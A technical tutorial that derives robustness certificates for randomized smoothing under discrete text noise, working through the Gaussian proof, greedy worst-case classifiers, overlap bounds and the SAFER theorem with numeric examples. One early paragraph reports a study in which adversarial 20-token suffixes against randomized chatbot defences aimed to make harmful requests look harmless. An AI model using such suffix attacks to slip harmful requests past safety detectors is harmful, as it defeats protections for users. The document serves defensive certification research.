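# Deriving robustness certificates for randomized smoothing with discrete noise

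## The guarantee to be derived and the Gaussian proof it starts from

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably hard to fool. The user runs the model on many randomly disturbed copies of an input and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that no small change to the input would change the result. This proof is called a robustness certificate. The best-known version of the method adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to images, and its proof fits on a page. Text calls for other kinds of noise, such as random word replacement, random masking or uniform draws from a list of substitutes. These have finitely many outcomes, and the Gaussian proof does not carry over to them without changes.

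Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, ran an existing synonym-swapping attack against BERT, a pretrained language model, on film reviews from IMDB, and accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. A defence that survives one attack may still fail against another, and only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran into the limits of testing with attacks when they studied randomized defences for chatbots. Their strongest attack could write a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which they argue should be able to make a harmful request look harmless, yet measured robustness stayed above 60%. They attribute this to the randomness obstructing the attack's search.

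### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a model has to label the sentence "the film was slow but never dull" as positive or negative. The sentence has n = 7 positions. The model is the base classifier, and the method assumes nothing about how it works. A noise distribution gives the probability of each possible noisy copy of the sentence. Under random word replacement, one copy might read "the kettle was slow but never dull". In *CluCERT* (2025), the noise masks some words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give a noisy copy. In this example, the base classifier returns "positive" on a noisy copy with probability p = 0.9.

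The attacker can replace words in the input, up to an L0 budget r. The L0 distance (or Hamming distance) between two inputs of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, and r is the largest distance allowed. Insertions and deletions fall outside the budget because they change the length. Ye and colleagues also require each new word to come from a fixed table of synonyms, but a plain L0 budget does not. With r = 1, the attacker may change "slow" to "sluggish" or "never" to "often", and the second change would reverse the verdict for any human reader. A certificate for r = 1 covers both changes, so it guarantees the same label even where a good reader would want a different one. The attacker may know everything about the base classifier and the noise distribution, but must choose the altered sentence before the noise is sampled.

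A certificate at budget r guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns the same label on the clean input x and on every altered input x' within L0 distance r of it. That label may still be wrong, so one checks it separately against the true answer.

*RobustMask* (2025), a defence for text-ranking models, relies on a simple reason to expect such guarantees to exist. If the noise hides most of the words and the attacker has altered only a few, a noisy copy will seldom show all of the altered words together, and those it does show are usually too few to mislead the model. A certificate quantifies these likelihoods.

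### The worst-case problem

Certifying the sentence by trying every altered version is impractical because the number of versions grows exponentially with the budget, and each version needs its own vote. With a vocabulary of V = 10,000 words, a budget of one change allows 69,993 altered sentences, and a budget of two allows about 2.1 billion more. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that checking a black-box model takes exponentially many predictions even for strings of zeros and ones, where the vocabulary has only two symbols.

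Smoothing allows a different approach, which uses a single fact about the base classifier: the value of p at the clean input. Let p' be the probability that the base classifier returns the same label on noisy copies of x'. Nobody has measured p'. But the real base classifier is one of the many conceivable classifiers that have this p, so its p' cannot be lower than the lowest value found among them. Lee and colleagues set the task up in this form, as two nested minimizations:

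smallest p' = min over x' within budget r, of min over base classifiers with the given p, of Pr(label on a noisy copy of x')

If the result is above one half, no other label can win the vote at any x' within the budget, and the certificate holds. For a fixed pair x and x', we call the inner minimum as a function of p the worst-case curve. Deriving a certificate for any new kind of noise requires computing this curve and then finding the x' that makes it lowest.

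The bound must hold for every conceivable classifier, including ones that no training procedure would produce, so it can be pessimistic for a sensible model. The test against one half is exact only when there are two labels. With more labels, a label with 45% of the vote may still win, but a certificate that requires a majority cannot cover it.

The certificate can also use a threshold other than one half. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which flag a prompt as harmful when the smoothed score reaches a threshold τ. The minimization is the same, and only the final comparison changes, from one half to τ.

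### The Gaussian case, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, solved the problem exactly for images. An image is a list of pixel values, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per value. The noise adds an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to each value. The attacker may move the image in any direction by a limited Euclidean (straight-line) distance. D is the distance from x to x'.

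Begin with the likelihood ratio: the probability (for continuous noise, the probability density) of a noisy copy z arising from x, divided by that of its arising from x'. For Gaussian noise this is

exp( (‖z − x'‖² − ‖z − x‖²) / 2σ² )

Expanding the brackets cancels the squared terms in z. Let s be how far z lies from x along the line towards x', ignoring sideways displacement. The ratio is then exp( (D² − 2Ds) / 2σ² ). A noisy image may have 150,000 coordinates, but the ratio depends on them only through s. The ratio falls as s grows and equals 1 halfway between the two images.

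The worst base classifier returns the label on a set of noisy copies that has probability p under x and the smallest possible probability under x'. This set contains the copies with the highest likelihood ratio, since they contribute most to p for each unit they add to p'. The ratio is higher when s is smaller, so the worst classifier returns the label up to some cut-off in s and another label beyond it. Geometrically, the set is a half-space, the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the attack.

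No other classifier with the same p can have a lower p'. Let t be the likelihood ratio at the boundary. A classifier that returns a different label on part of the near side must make up the lost probability on part of the far side to keep the same p. Let q be that probability, measured under x. The ratio is at least t on the near side, so the loss there lowers p' by at most q/t. The ratio is below t on the far side, so the gain there raises p' by more than q/t. Together, these changes never lower p'. A classifier with a larger p cannot have a lower p' either, so a lower bound on p, such as one estimated from a sample of noisy copies, is enough for a valid certificate.

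The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below u, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For noisy copies of x, s is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a cut-off at σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the half-space probability p, as required. For noisy copies of x' the mean of s is D instead. The probability of falling below the same cut-off is then

p' = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

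This is the worst-case curve for Gaussian noise. It is above one half exactly when D < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The outer minimum needs no further computation, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so all altered images at distance D give the same curve.

With p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. An attacker who moves the image by one σ can lower p' to Φ(0.28), or about 0.61, which is still above 1/2, so the label doesn't change. At 1.5σ the worst case is about 0.41, and the label is no longer guaranteed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius for a detector with threshold τ as σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1 the radius doubles to 2.56σ, but the lower threshold makes the detector flag more inputs in general.

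Cohen and colleagues also treat more than two labels. If the runner-up has probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For a label with probability 0.6 and a runner-up with probability 0.2, this radius is 0.55σ, compared with 0.25σ from the majority test. However, their practical algorithm sets q to 1 − p because estimating both probabilities at once takes more statistical care. With this choice, the radius reduces to the simpler formula.

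The bound is tight. No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the half-space is itself a base classifier with the given p, and a shift just beyond the radius changes its smoothed label. The certified radius equals the true one for linear base classifiers, but for others the true radius can be larger by any amount. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier on a line that returns one label everywhere except in a short interval around zero. With σ = 1 and an interval reaching about 0.61 to either side, p at zero is 0.54 and the certified radius is 0.1. Noise centred at zero hits the interval most often, so p is lowest there and the smoothed label is the same along the entire line. The true radius is therefore infinite, which cannot be inferred from p at zero alone.

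### The lemma behind the half-space

The exchange argument is much older than smoothing. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), asked how best to decide between two hypotheses about where an observation came from. A test specifies the observations for which one rejects the first hypothesis, the null, in favour of the second, the alternative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns tests that reject a true null with at most some chosen probability. Among them, the test most likely to reject a false null rejects it for the observations most probable under the alternative relative to the null.

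In smoothing, the null hypothesis is that a noisy copy came from the clean input x, and the alternative is that it came from x'. The base classifier is the test, and it rejects the null when it returns any label other than the one in question. It rejects a true null with probability 1 − p and a false one with probability 1 − p'. The best test makes 1 − p' as large as possible for a given 1 − p, so it is the worst base classifier. (The remark in which Cohen and colleagues explain this has a misprint. The error to keep rare is answering "x'" when the copy came from x.) A certificate is in effect a proof that the noise has made x and x' too hard to tell apart. In the example above, the best test with a 10% rate of false alarms detects a shift of one σ only 39% of the time.

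The 1933 paper also contains the half-space. Its first example tests the mean of several Gaussian measurements with known spread. The best rejection regions are half-spaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to the line on which all the measurements are equal. A change in the mean shifts the measurements in the direction of this line.

### What fails for words

Neyman and Pearson remark that their general argument works the same way for sums and integrals, but they prove the lemma only for continuous probability distributions. The difference between the discrete and continuous cases matters for text.

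Word substitutions have no half-space, because words have no natural positions along a line and turning "slow" into "sluggish" is not a shift by some distance in some direction. The Gaussian certificate can still be applied to strings of zeros and ones, where changing r positions moves the string a Euclidean distance of √r. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the Gaussian radius is 1.28, which covers one changed position (distance 1) but not two (distance about 1.41). But Lee and colleagues prove that if the classifier first rounds each noisy value back to zero or one, a certificate computed directly for the resulting discrete noise is never weaker than the Gaussian one.

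The next difficulty is that many noisy copies can have the same likelihood ratio. Suppose the noise masks each of the seven words with probability one half, and the attacker changes "slow". The clean sentence has 128 equally likely noisy copies. In 64 of them "slow" is visible, and the altered sentence cannot produce these, so their likelihood ratio is infinite. In the other 64 the changed word is masked, so both sentences produce each copy with equal probability and the ratio is 1. A cut-off on the ratio can therefore include the first 64 copies, which gives p = 0.5, or all 128, which gives p = 1, but no cut-off gives p = 0.9. Delattre and colleagues attribute the lack of a closed formula for discrete noise to this concentration of probability at single values of the ratio. The solution has to let the worst classifier return the label on only a fraction of a tied group, and a greedy procedure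 can compute that fraction.

The number of copies is also a problem. Under random replacement from 10,000 words, the seven-word sentence has 10²⁸ possible noisy copies, and the exponent grows in proportion to the length. The Gaussian proof also covered an enormous space, but its likelihood ratio reduced the problem to one dimension and a single evaluation of Φ. For discrete noise, the proof must instead use ties, grouping copies that have the same likelihood ratio. The worst case depends only on each group's total probability under x and under x'. In the masking example, the copies of the clean sentence form two groups, and would still form two if the sentence had a thousand words.

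## Finding the worst classifier when the noise has finitely many outcomes

When the noise has finitely many outcomes, the proof represents a base classifier only as a list of numbers, one for each possible noisy copy z. The number h(z), which we call the vote on z, is the probability that the classifier returns the label in question on z. Most classifiers always return the same label for the same text, so their votes are 0 or 1. The proof also allows votes between 0 and 1, which describe randomized classifiers and detectors that return a score such as 0.4. Allowing these votes also makes the minimization much easier to solve.

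Let P(z) be the probability that the noise turns x into z, and P'(z) the probability that it turns x' into z. Averaging the votes with these weights gives p and p', so the worst-case problem for a fixed pair x and x' becomes

minimize Σ h(z) P'(z)

subject to Σ h(z) P(z) = p, and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1 for every z

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown votes. Lee and colleagues solved it for discrete noise, and later certificates build on their solution. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes the solution as the least robust classifier among those with the same p.

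A one-word input is small enough to solve by hand. The input is "slow", and the vocabulary has V = 4 words: "slow", "brisk", "dull" and "tense". The noise is uniform substitution with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, so "slow" stays as it is with probability 0.7 and becomes each of the other words with probability 0.1. The attacker changes the input to "brisk". The noise then produces "brisk" with probability 0.7 and each of the other words, including "slow", with probability 0.1. For p = 0.8 the program has four unknowns:

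minimize 0.1 h(slow) + 0.1 h(dull) + 0.1 h(tense) + 0.7 h(brisk)

subject to 0.7 h(slow) + 0.1 h(dull) + 0.1 h(tense) + 0.1 h(brisk) = 0.8

### Merging copies with the same likelihood ratio

For the seven-word sentence, the program would have 10²⁸ unknowns. Merging outcomes with the same likelihood ratio reduces this number. In the example, "dull" and "tense" both have likelihood ratio 0.1/0.1 = 1. A vote of 1 on "dull" and 0 on "tense" adds 0.1 to p and 0.1 to p'. A vote of one half on both words adds the same amounts, so the two classifiers are equivalent in the program.

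The same holds for any likelihood-ratio class. If the ratio is c, then P(z) = c P'(z) for every copy z in the class. Replacing each vote in the class with the average vote, weighted by P, leaves the class's contribution to p unchanged. Its contribution to p' is its contribution to p divided by c, so that is unchanged too. Lee and colleagues use this step to turn any classifier into one that votes uniformly within each class and has the same p and p'. The program then needs only one unknown per class, along with the total probability (the mass) of each class under x and under x'.

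Dividing by c doesn't work when c is infinite or zero. The ratio is infinite for copies that only x can produce, which add to p but not to p'. It is zero for copies that only x' can produce. These can only raise p', so the worst classifier gives them a vote of 0. Masking produces both kinds of copies, but uniform substitution produces neither because it can turn any word into any other.

| Noisy copies | Mass under x | Mass under x' | Likelihood ratio | Increase in p' per unit of p |
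|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 1/7 |
| "dull", "tense" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| "brisk" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 7 |

This table also describes a one-word change in a sentence of any length, with the same V, a and b. The noise has the same distribution for x and x' at positions where their words match, so those positions cancel out of the ratio and their probabilities sum to one in the masses.

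### Filling from the highest ratio down

We can solve the program using the last column of the table. A classifier needs a total probability of p under x, and each unit of that probability adds one over the likelihood ratio to p'. The worst classifier therefore gives a vote of 1 to classes in descending order of likelihood ratio until the total under x reaches p. The class in which this happens gets only the fraction needed to reach p exactly, and all classes below it get 0.

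For p = 0.8, "slow" gets a vote of 1, which contributes 0.7 to p and 0.1 to p'. The remaining 0.1 of p comes from "dull" and "tense". Their combined probability is 0.2, so each gets a vote of one half, which also adds 0.1 to p'. "Brisk" gets a vote of 0. The bound is therefore p' = 0.2, so a label with 80% of the vote on "slow" may have only 20% on "brisk".

In general, number the classes from the highest ratio down. Let class i have mass P_i under x, mass P'_i under x' and ratio c_i, and let H be the class in which the running total reaches p. The worst-case curve is

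p' = P'_1 + … + P'_{H−1} + (p − P_1 − … − P_{H−1}) / c_H

No other choice of votes does better. If votes break this order, some class with a high ratio c has a vote below 1, while another class with a lower ratio d has a vote above 0. We can raise the first vote and lower the second so that a small amount ε of probability under x moves from the low-ratio class to the high-ratio class. This keeps p the same but changes p' by ε/c − ε/d, which is negative because c is larger than d, so the original votes did not minimize p'. A minimum exists because the program minimizes a continuous function over a closed and bounded set, so it must be reached by votes that follow the order. For a given p, all such votes produce the same p', so they all reach the minimum.

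Suppose a classifier returns the label only on "slow" and "brisk". Then p and p' are both 0.8, so the attack does not lower the label's probability. If the classifier instead returns the label only on "slow" and "dull", p is still 0.8 but p' falls to 0.2.

Chen and colleagues prove the result with this two-way exchange. Lee and colleagues compare the greedy solution with an arbitrary alternative across all classes at once, as in the argument for the Gaussian half-space but with sums in place of integrals. Their proof does not need a separate remark that a minimum exists.

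Chen and colleagues describe this as a fractional knapsack problem, after the textbook problem of packing a bag with divisible goods. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under x and whose value is its probability under x'. The task is to fill a bag of capacity p exactly while keeping the total value as low as possible, whereas the textbook problem maximizes value and lets the bag stay partly empty. The solution is the same as that of Lee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues credit them for it, along with Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), who had already written it as a linear program with a greedy solution in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. Delattre and colleagues also treat "fractional knapsack" as a change of terminology. Recognizing the problem as a knapsack does not improve the bound, but it shows that a standard algorithm applies.

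Scholten and colleagues trace the lemma to a 1950 paper by K. D. Tocher, which extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma to discrete variables.

### The partly filled class

A fractional vote corresponds to a coin toss in a statistical test, which rejects the null hypothesis with a fixed probability when the observation falls in the tied group. A deterministic base classifier cannot toss coins, but it can often achieve the same effect by splitting the tied group. At p = 0.8, it can return the label on "slow" and "dull" and a different label on "tense" and "brisk". Its votes are then all 0 or 1, and they give p = 0.8 and p' = 0.2, the same values as the greedy solution.

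The greedy solution can require a fraction of a copy. In the earlier masking example with p = 0.9, it takes all 64 copies that show "slow" and 80% of the 64 that hide it, or 51.2 copies, which gives p' = 0.4. A classifier with 0/1 votes can take 51 of the copies that hide "slow", for p = 0.898, or 52, for p = 0.906, but it cannot have p = 0.9 exactly.

The certificate is still valid for classifiers with 0/1 votes, since the program minimizes over them too. At worst the bound is slightly pessimistic, because the classifier that attains it has a fractional vote. The gap is usually tiny when each class has many copies, since one copy more or less hardly changes the total, but it can matter when there are few. In the one-word example, no classifier with 0/1 votes has p = 0.85, and the next possible value, 0.9, has a bound of 0.3, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.85. Chen and colleagues also give a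 version restricted to 0/1 votes, which can be tighter but generally takes too much computation to be practical.

### The shape of the worst-case curve

Letting p grow from 0 to 1 fills the classes one after another and traces out the whole worst-case curve. In the one-word example it has three straight pieces:

p' = p/7, for p from 0 to 0.7

p' = p − 0.6, for p from 0.7 to 0.9

p' = 7p − 6, for p from 0.9 to 1

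While a class is filling, every unit of p adds the same amount to p', so the curve is piecewise linear, with one piece per class. The slope of each piece is one over that class's likelihood ratio. Slopes are never negative, so the curve never falls. Classes fill in order of decreasing likelihood ratio, so the slopes increase from left to right and the curve is convex.

The guaranteed p' is convex in p, so it rises fastest when p is close to 1. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.65 increases the guarantee by less than 0.01, while raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 0.3 to 0.65.

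Because the curve is convex, its value at an average p never exceeds the average of its values at the individual p's. A bound computed from the average p therefore holds for the average p', though it can be much looser than the average of the individual bounds. For example, two inputs with p = 0.7 and p = 1 have bounds of 0.1 and 1, which average 0.55, while the curve at their average p of 0.85 gives only 0.25. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) seek averaged guarantees of this kind in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* They replace the slow certificate with a faster substitute and limit how often, on average over inputs, it accepts an altered input whose label has flipped. In one version, they keep this rate below a tolerance α under attack by limiting the rate on noisy copies of clean inputs to the value of the worst-case curve at α. The curve applies to this error rate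 as well as to a vote because its derivation uses only the probability of an event under the noise.

The two ends of the curve depend on which copies x and x' have in common. Lee and colleagues show that the curve rises strictly from the start if every copy of x could also have come from x'. If, in addition, every copy of x' could have come from x, the curve reaches 1 at p = 1. Uniform substitution meets both conditions, so a classifier with p = 1 must return the label on every possible text, and no attack can change its vote. The masking example meets neither condition. Its curve stays at zero until p = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1, so even p = 1 guarantees only p' = 0.5. Because that is not a majority, the majority test can never certify a one-word change under this noise.

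### The least p that certifies a budget

Computing p' from p answers the question for one input. It is often more convenient to work in the other direction and find how large p must be for p' to exceed one half. Lee and colleagues do this with the same filling procedure, but they stop when the running total under x' reaches one half and then take the total under x.

In the one-word example, the totals under x and x' start at (0, 0). Adding "slow" gives (0.7, 0.1), and adding "dull" and "tense" gives (0.9, 0.3). Adding all of "brisk" would raise the total under x' to 1, but only 0.2 more is needed. Each unit of p' from "brisk" adds 1/7 of a unit to p, so p grows by 0.2/7, or about 0.029, and the least p is about 0.929. A certificate for one changed word requires p above this value, so a program should round it up to keep the certificate valid, storing 0.929 rather than 0.928.

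Chen and colleagues prove that under uniform substitution, each point (p, p') on the worst-case curve gives a second point on it, (1 − p', 1 − p). This holds because exchanging "slow" and "brisk" in every noisy copy swaps the roles of x and x', which turns the worst classifier for the label into the worst classifier for the event that any other label is returned. At p = 0.5 the curve gives p' = 0.5/7, or about 0.071. The second point is therefore p = 1 − 0.071 = 0.929 and p' = 0.5, which agrees with the filling procedure.

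The least p depends on the noise and the budget but not on the input or the model, so one can compute it once for each r = 1, 2, 3, … and store the results. To certify a new input, one estimates p and finds the largest r whose stored value is below the estimate. For a detector with threshold τ, the procedure stops at τ instead of one half. In the one-word example, a detector with τ = 0.1 needs a p of only 0.7.

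As in the Gaussian case, a lower bound on p is enough, because the curve never falls as p increases. Chen and colleagues give a short proof that does not need the formula for the curve. They take the worst votes for the true p and multiply each by q/p, where q is the smaller estimate. The new votes still lie between 0 and 1, their total under x is q, and their total under x' shrinks by the same factor. So the minimum at q cannot be higher than the minimum at p. If p is really 0.97 but the sample supports only 0.94, the guaranteed p' drops from 0.79 to 0.58, and the certificate still holds.

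When a label can win without a majority, Bojchevski and colleagues run the procedure in both directions. Filling from the highest ratio down gives the lowest p' for the winning label, and filling from the lowest ratio up gives the highest p' for a competitor. Suppose the winner has p = 0.9 on "slow" and five other labels have 0.02 each. The majority test fails because 0.9 is below 0.929. But the winner keeps at least 0.3 on "brisk", while each competitor can reach at most 7 × 0.02 = 0.14, so the label cannot change. Bojchevski and colleagues note that estimating several probabilities at once makes each estimate more conservative, so the majority test sometimes certifies more.

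### What tight means

The greedy votes form a base classifier with the measured p, as the half-space does in the Gaussian case, and this classifier's p' equals the bound. Chen and colleagues call such a bound tight, meaning that no method that uses only p can guarantee a higher p'.

The bound is tight because some classifier satisfying the constraint attains it. Lee and colleagues, and later Bojchevski and colleagues, instead call it tight because the real base classifier satisfies the constraint, but this only shows that the bound is valid. Simplifying a derivation can produce a bound that is still valid for the real classifier but lower than necessary.

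A tight bound can also be far from a particular model's true robustness. Lee and colleagues tested this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, which are small enough for them to check every possible change of one or two pixels. For one changed pixel, their certificate covered 92.1% of the test images with a correct label, while the exhaustive search found that 95.4% were safe. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. They attribute the gap to the range of classifiers the bound must cover, and narrowing the gap requires more knowledge about the model.

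### Reducing all altered inputs to one number

So far x' has been fixed, but a certificate must cover every altered input within the budget. For uniform substitution, all altered inputs at the same L0 distance have the same worst-case curve, so one computation covers them all.

One attack on "the film was slow but never dull" changes "slow" to "sluggish", and another changes "never" to "often". We can relabel the noisy copies by swapping the words in the fourth and sixth positions and translating each word as it moves. A word moving from the fourth position to the sixth changes from "slow" to "never" or from "sluggish" to "often", and a word moving the other way changes back. Every other word also gets its own translation, so different copies stay different. This relabelling leaves the clean sentence unchanged and turns the sentence with "sluggish" into the sentence with "often".

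Under uniform substitution, the probability of a noisy copy depends only on how many of its words match the input at their positions. The relabelling preserves every match. A copy therefore has the same probability under the clean sentence before and after relabelling, and its probability under the "sluggish" sentence equals that of the relabelled copy under the "often" sentence. Relabelling turns any votes against one attack into votes against the other with the same p and p', so the two minimums are equal. Chen and colleagues write out this construction for any two altered inputs at the same distance. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing every pair to a standard pair, a string of zeros and the same string with its first r entries changed to ones.

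The budget also allows fewer than r changes, but these never give a lower minimum than exactly r changes. If the attacker changes one more position, we can modify the worst classifier against r − 1 changes to discard the noisy word at that position, draw a new one from the noise distribution for the clean input, and then vote as before. The modified classifier has the same p and p' as the original, so the minimum for r changes is no higher than the minimum for r − 1. We therefore only need to compute the curve for exactly r changes. For the seven-word sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a budget of two requires one curve instead of about 2.1 billion.

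The bound is the same for both changes, even though a real classifier may ignore "sluggish" completely and reverse its prediction at "often". This symmetry arises because the program minimizes over all classifiers, including one that is as sensitive to the first change as the real one is to the second.

The argument also requires noise that treats all words and positions alike. Bojchevski and colleagues study binary strings with noise that flips ones more often than zeros. The curve then depends on both how many ones the attacker changes to zeros and how many zeros the attacker changes to ones.

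## Noise drawn uniformly from a set: measuring the overlap

With the simplest discrete noise, each input has a finite set of noisy copies, and one is drawn uniformly at random. If the sets for x and x' have the same size, the worst-case curve depends only on the fraction of copies they share.

The input is again the single word "slow", but the noise now replaces it with a word drawn uniformly from a fixed list of 10 that includes "slow" itself. The attacker changes the input to "sluggish", whose own list of 10 shares 8 words with the first. Two words can come only from "slow", so their likelihood ratio is infinite. The eight shared words have ratio 1, and the two words that can come only from "sluggish" have ratio 0.

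The worst classifier starts with the two words that only "slow" can produce. They add 0.2 to p and nothing to p'. The rest of p has to come from the shared words, which add as much to p' as to p. For p = 0.9 this leaves p' = 0.7. Writing ω for the overlap probability, which is 0.8 here, the curve for any two sets of equal size is

p' = max(0, p − (1 − ω))

We call 1 − ω the loss. The earlier masking example fits this formula too, with a loss of one half.

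A competing label's probability can rise by as much as the winning label's can fall, because the worst-case classifier may return that competing label on every noisy copy that only x' can produce. A runner-up with probability 0.1 on "slow" can therefore reach 0.3 on "sluggish".

Lee and colleagues first apply the same argument to noise that moves each coordinate of an input by a uniform amount between −γ and γ. The noisy copies fill a box, and ω is the share of that box that lies inside the box around x'. They call the resulting certificate inadequate. Moving one coordinate by γ puts half the box outside the overlap, so even p = 1 cannot guarantee a majority. Word lists have the same limit, so two lists of 10 must share at least 6 words for any certificate to be possible.

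### The loss as a total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Returning the label is an event, so p' can never be lower than p minus this distance, whatever the noise. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, uses an identity that makes the distance easy to read off:

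total variation distance = 1 − Σ min(P(z), P'(z))

With equal-sized sets, the smaller of the two probabilities is the common value on shared copies and zero elsewhere. The sum is then ω and the distance is the loss. (The loss is also the δ for which (0, δ)-differential privacy holds between x and x'.)

For other kinds of noise, subtracting the total variation distance gives a valid lower bound, but often a loose one. In the earlier example of uniform substitution with four words, the distance is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The middle piece of that worst-case curve was p' = p − 0.6, so the two bounds agree for p between 0.7 and 0.9. At p = 0.95, the curve gives a lower bound of 0.65, while subtraction gives only 0.35.

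### Sentences with one list per word

Now let the noise replace every word in a sentence by an independent draw from that word's own list. A noisy copy of the clean sentence could also have come from the altered one only if the draw at every changed position falls among the shared words. The unchanged positions have identical lists, so they never rule a copy out. Since the draws are independent, the overlaps multiply:

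ω = ω₁ × ω₂ × … × ω_r, with one factor for each changed position

Suppose each list has 10 entries, and a change replaces a list with one that shares 8 of them. One change then lowers a label's probability by at most 0.2. Two changes leave 64 of the 100 pairs of draws in common, so they lower it by at most 0.36, and three changes lower it by at most 0.488. A label with p = 0.9 therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.7 after one change, 0.54 after two and 0.412 after three. The majority test requires more than 0.5, so it certifies up to two changes.

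Multiplying overlaps does not give the exact total variation distance for every kind of noise. For two independent parts with distances d₁ and d₂, Kontorovich cites the general bound d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, which means the joint overlap is at least the product of the separate ones. Under uniform substitution, it can be larger than the product. With the four-word vocabulary, each changed position has an overlap of 0.4, so the product for two changes is 0.16, but the exact overlap is 0.28. The difference comes from copies that match x at one changed position and x' at the other, which both sentences produce with the same probability.

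No efficient method is known for computing the exact distance in general. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel, 2024) proves that the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Equal-sized lists avoid this difficulty because any copy that both sentences can produce is equally likely from either.

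Altered sentences at the same L0 distance can have different curves here, unlike under uniform substitution, so the attacker's choice matters. Suppose that in "the film was slow but never dull" each word's list has 10 words. The list for "slow" shares 8 words with the list for "sluggish" and 9 with the list for "unhurried", so "sluggish" is the more damaging substitute, with an overlap of 0.8. Suppose also that the lowest overlap is 0.7 for "dull" and 0.9 for "film", and that the other four words have no permitted substitutes. An attacker allowed one change replaces "dull", for a loss of 0.3. A second change, to "slow", raises the loss to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. At p = 0.9 the guarantee drops from 0.6 to 0.46, so the certificate covers only one change.

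The choice at one position doesn't affect the overlap at another, so we can find the worst altered sentence without searching over combinations. We take the lowest overlap at each position, sort these values and multiply the r smallest. The same altered sentence is worst for every p.

### The SAFER theorem

Ye and colleagues built their certificate for synonym attacks on this calculation. They keep two lists for each word. The synonym set contains the words that the attacker may write in its place, and the perturbation set contains the words that the noise may draw. The theorem has these premises:

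- The noise draws a replacement for each position independently, with equal probability for every word in the perturbation set. Independence is what lets the overlaps multiply.
- A word and each of its synonyms have perturbation sets of the same size. Unrelated words may have sets of different sizes.
- The attacker changes at most r positions and takes each new word from the synonym set of the word it replaces.

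For each word, one finds the smallest share of its perturbation set that also belongs to the perturbation set of some synonym. The loss is one minus the product of the r smallest shares in the sentence. The theorem states that no permitted attack can raise or lower the probability of any label by more than this loss. (In the paper, a q with a lower-case subscript is the overlap for a word, while a q with a capital subscript is the loss for the sentence.)

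Their proof uses a multiplier in place of the greedy filling. For any votes h between 0 and 1 and any λ ≥ 0,

p' = λp − Σ h(z)(λP(z) − P'(z)) ≥ λp − Σ max(0, λP(z) − P'(z))

Every λ gives a valid lower bound, and the best λ is the slope of the worst-case curve at p. When the sets are the same size and p is above the loss, that slope is 1. The terms for shared copies are then zero, and the terms for copies that only x can produce add up to the loss, so the bound is p minus the loss, as before.

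Ye and colleagues certify a sentence when the winning label's lead over the runner-up is more than twice the loss, because the winner's probability may fall by up to the loss while the runner-up's rises by up to the same amount. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a loss of 0.36, the lead of 0.8 exceeds 0.72 and the certificate holds. This test is equivalent to the majority test when there are only two labels, but with more labels it can certify cases the majority test misses, such as a label with probability 0.45 against a runner-up with 0.15 when the loss is 0.1.

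They also prove that the bound is tight by constructing a classifier with the same two probabilities on the clean sentence. It returns the winning label on all copies that only x can produce, returns the runner-up on all copies that only x' can produce, and divides the shared copies so that both probabilities match the required values. One case of the printed definition has an intersection sign where it needs a union. The classifier needs no fractional votes, because a classifier with 0/1 votes returns the label on a whole number of equally likely copies, and the loss also corresponds to a whole number of them.

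### How the lists get equal sizes

The equal-size premise would fail if each word's set contained all of its synonyms. Ye and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, which represent words as points so that related words lie close together, and adjust them to keep antonyms apart. They count two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their adjusted vectors is at least 0.8. This relation is symmetric, but some words have more synonyms than others.

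They therefore form groups by following chains of synonyms. If "slow" is a synonym of "sluggish" and "sluggish" of "torpid", all three belong to one group even if "slow" and "torpid" are not synonyms. A word's perturbation set consists of the K most similar words in its group, or the whole group if it has fewer than K. Synonyms belong to the same group, so their perturbation sets have the same size. In a group smaller than K, all words have the same perturbation set, so the overlap is 1 and swapping one for another does not change the distribution of the noised input.

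K controls a trade-off. Ye and colleagues measured it on IMDB film reviews with a small convolutional network, allowing the attacker to change every word that had a synonym.

| K | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

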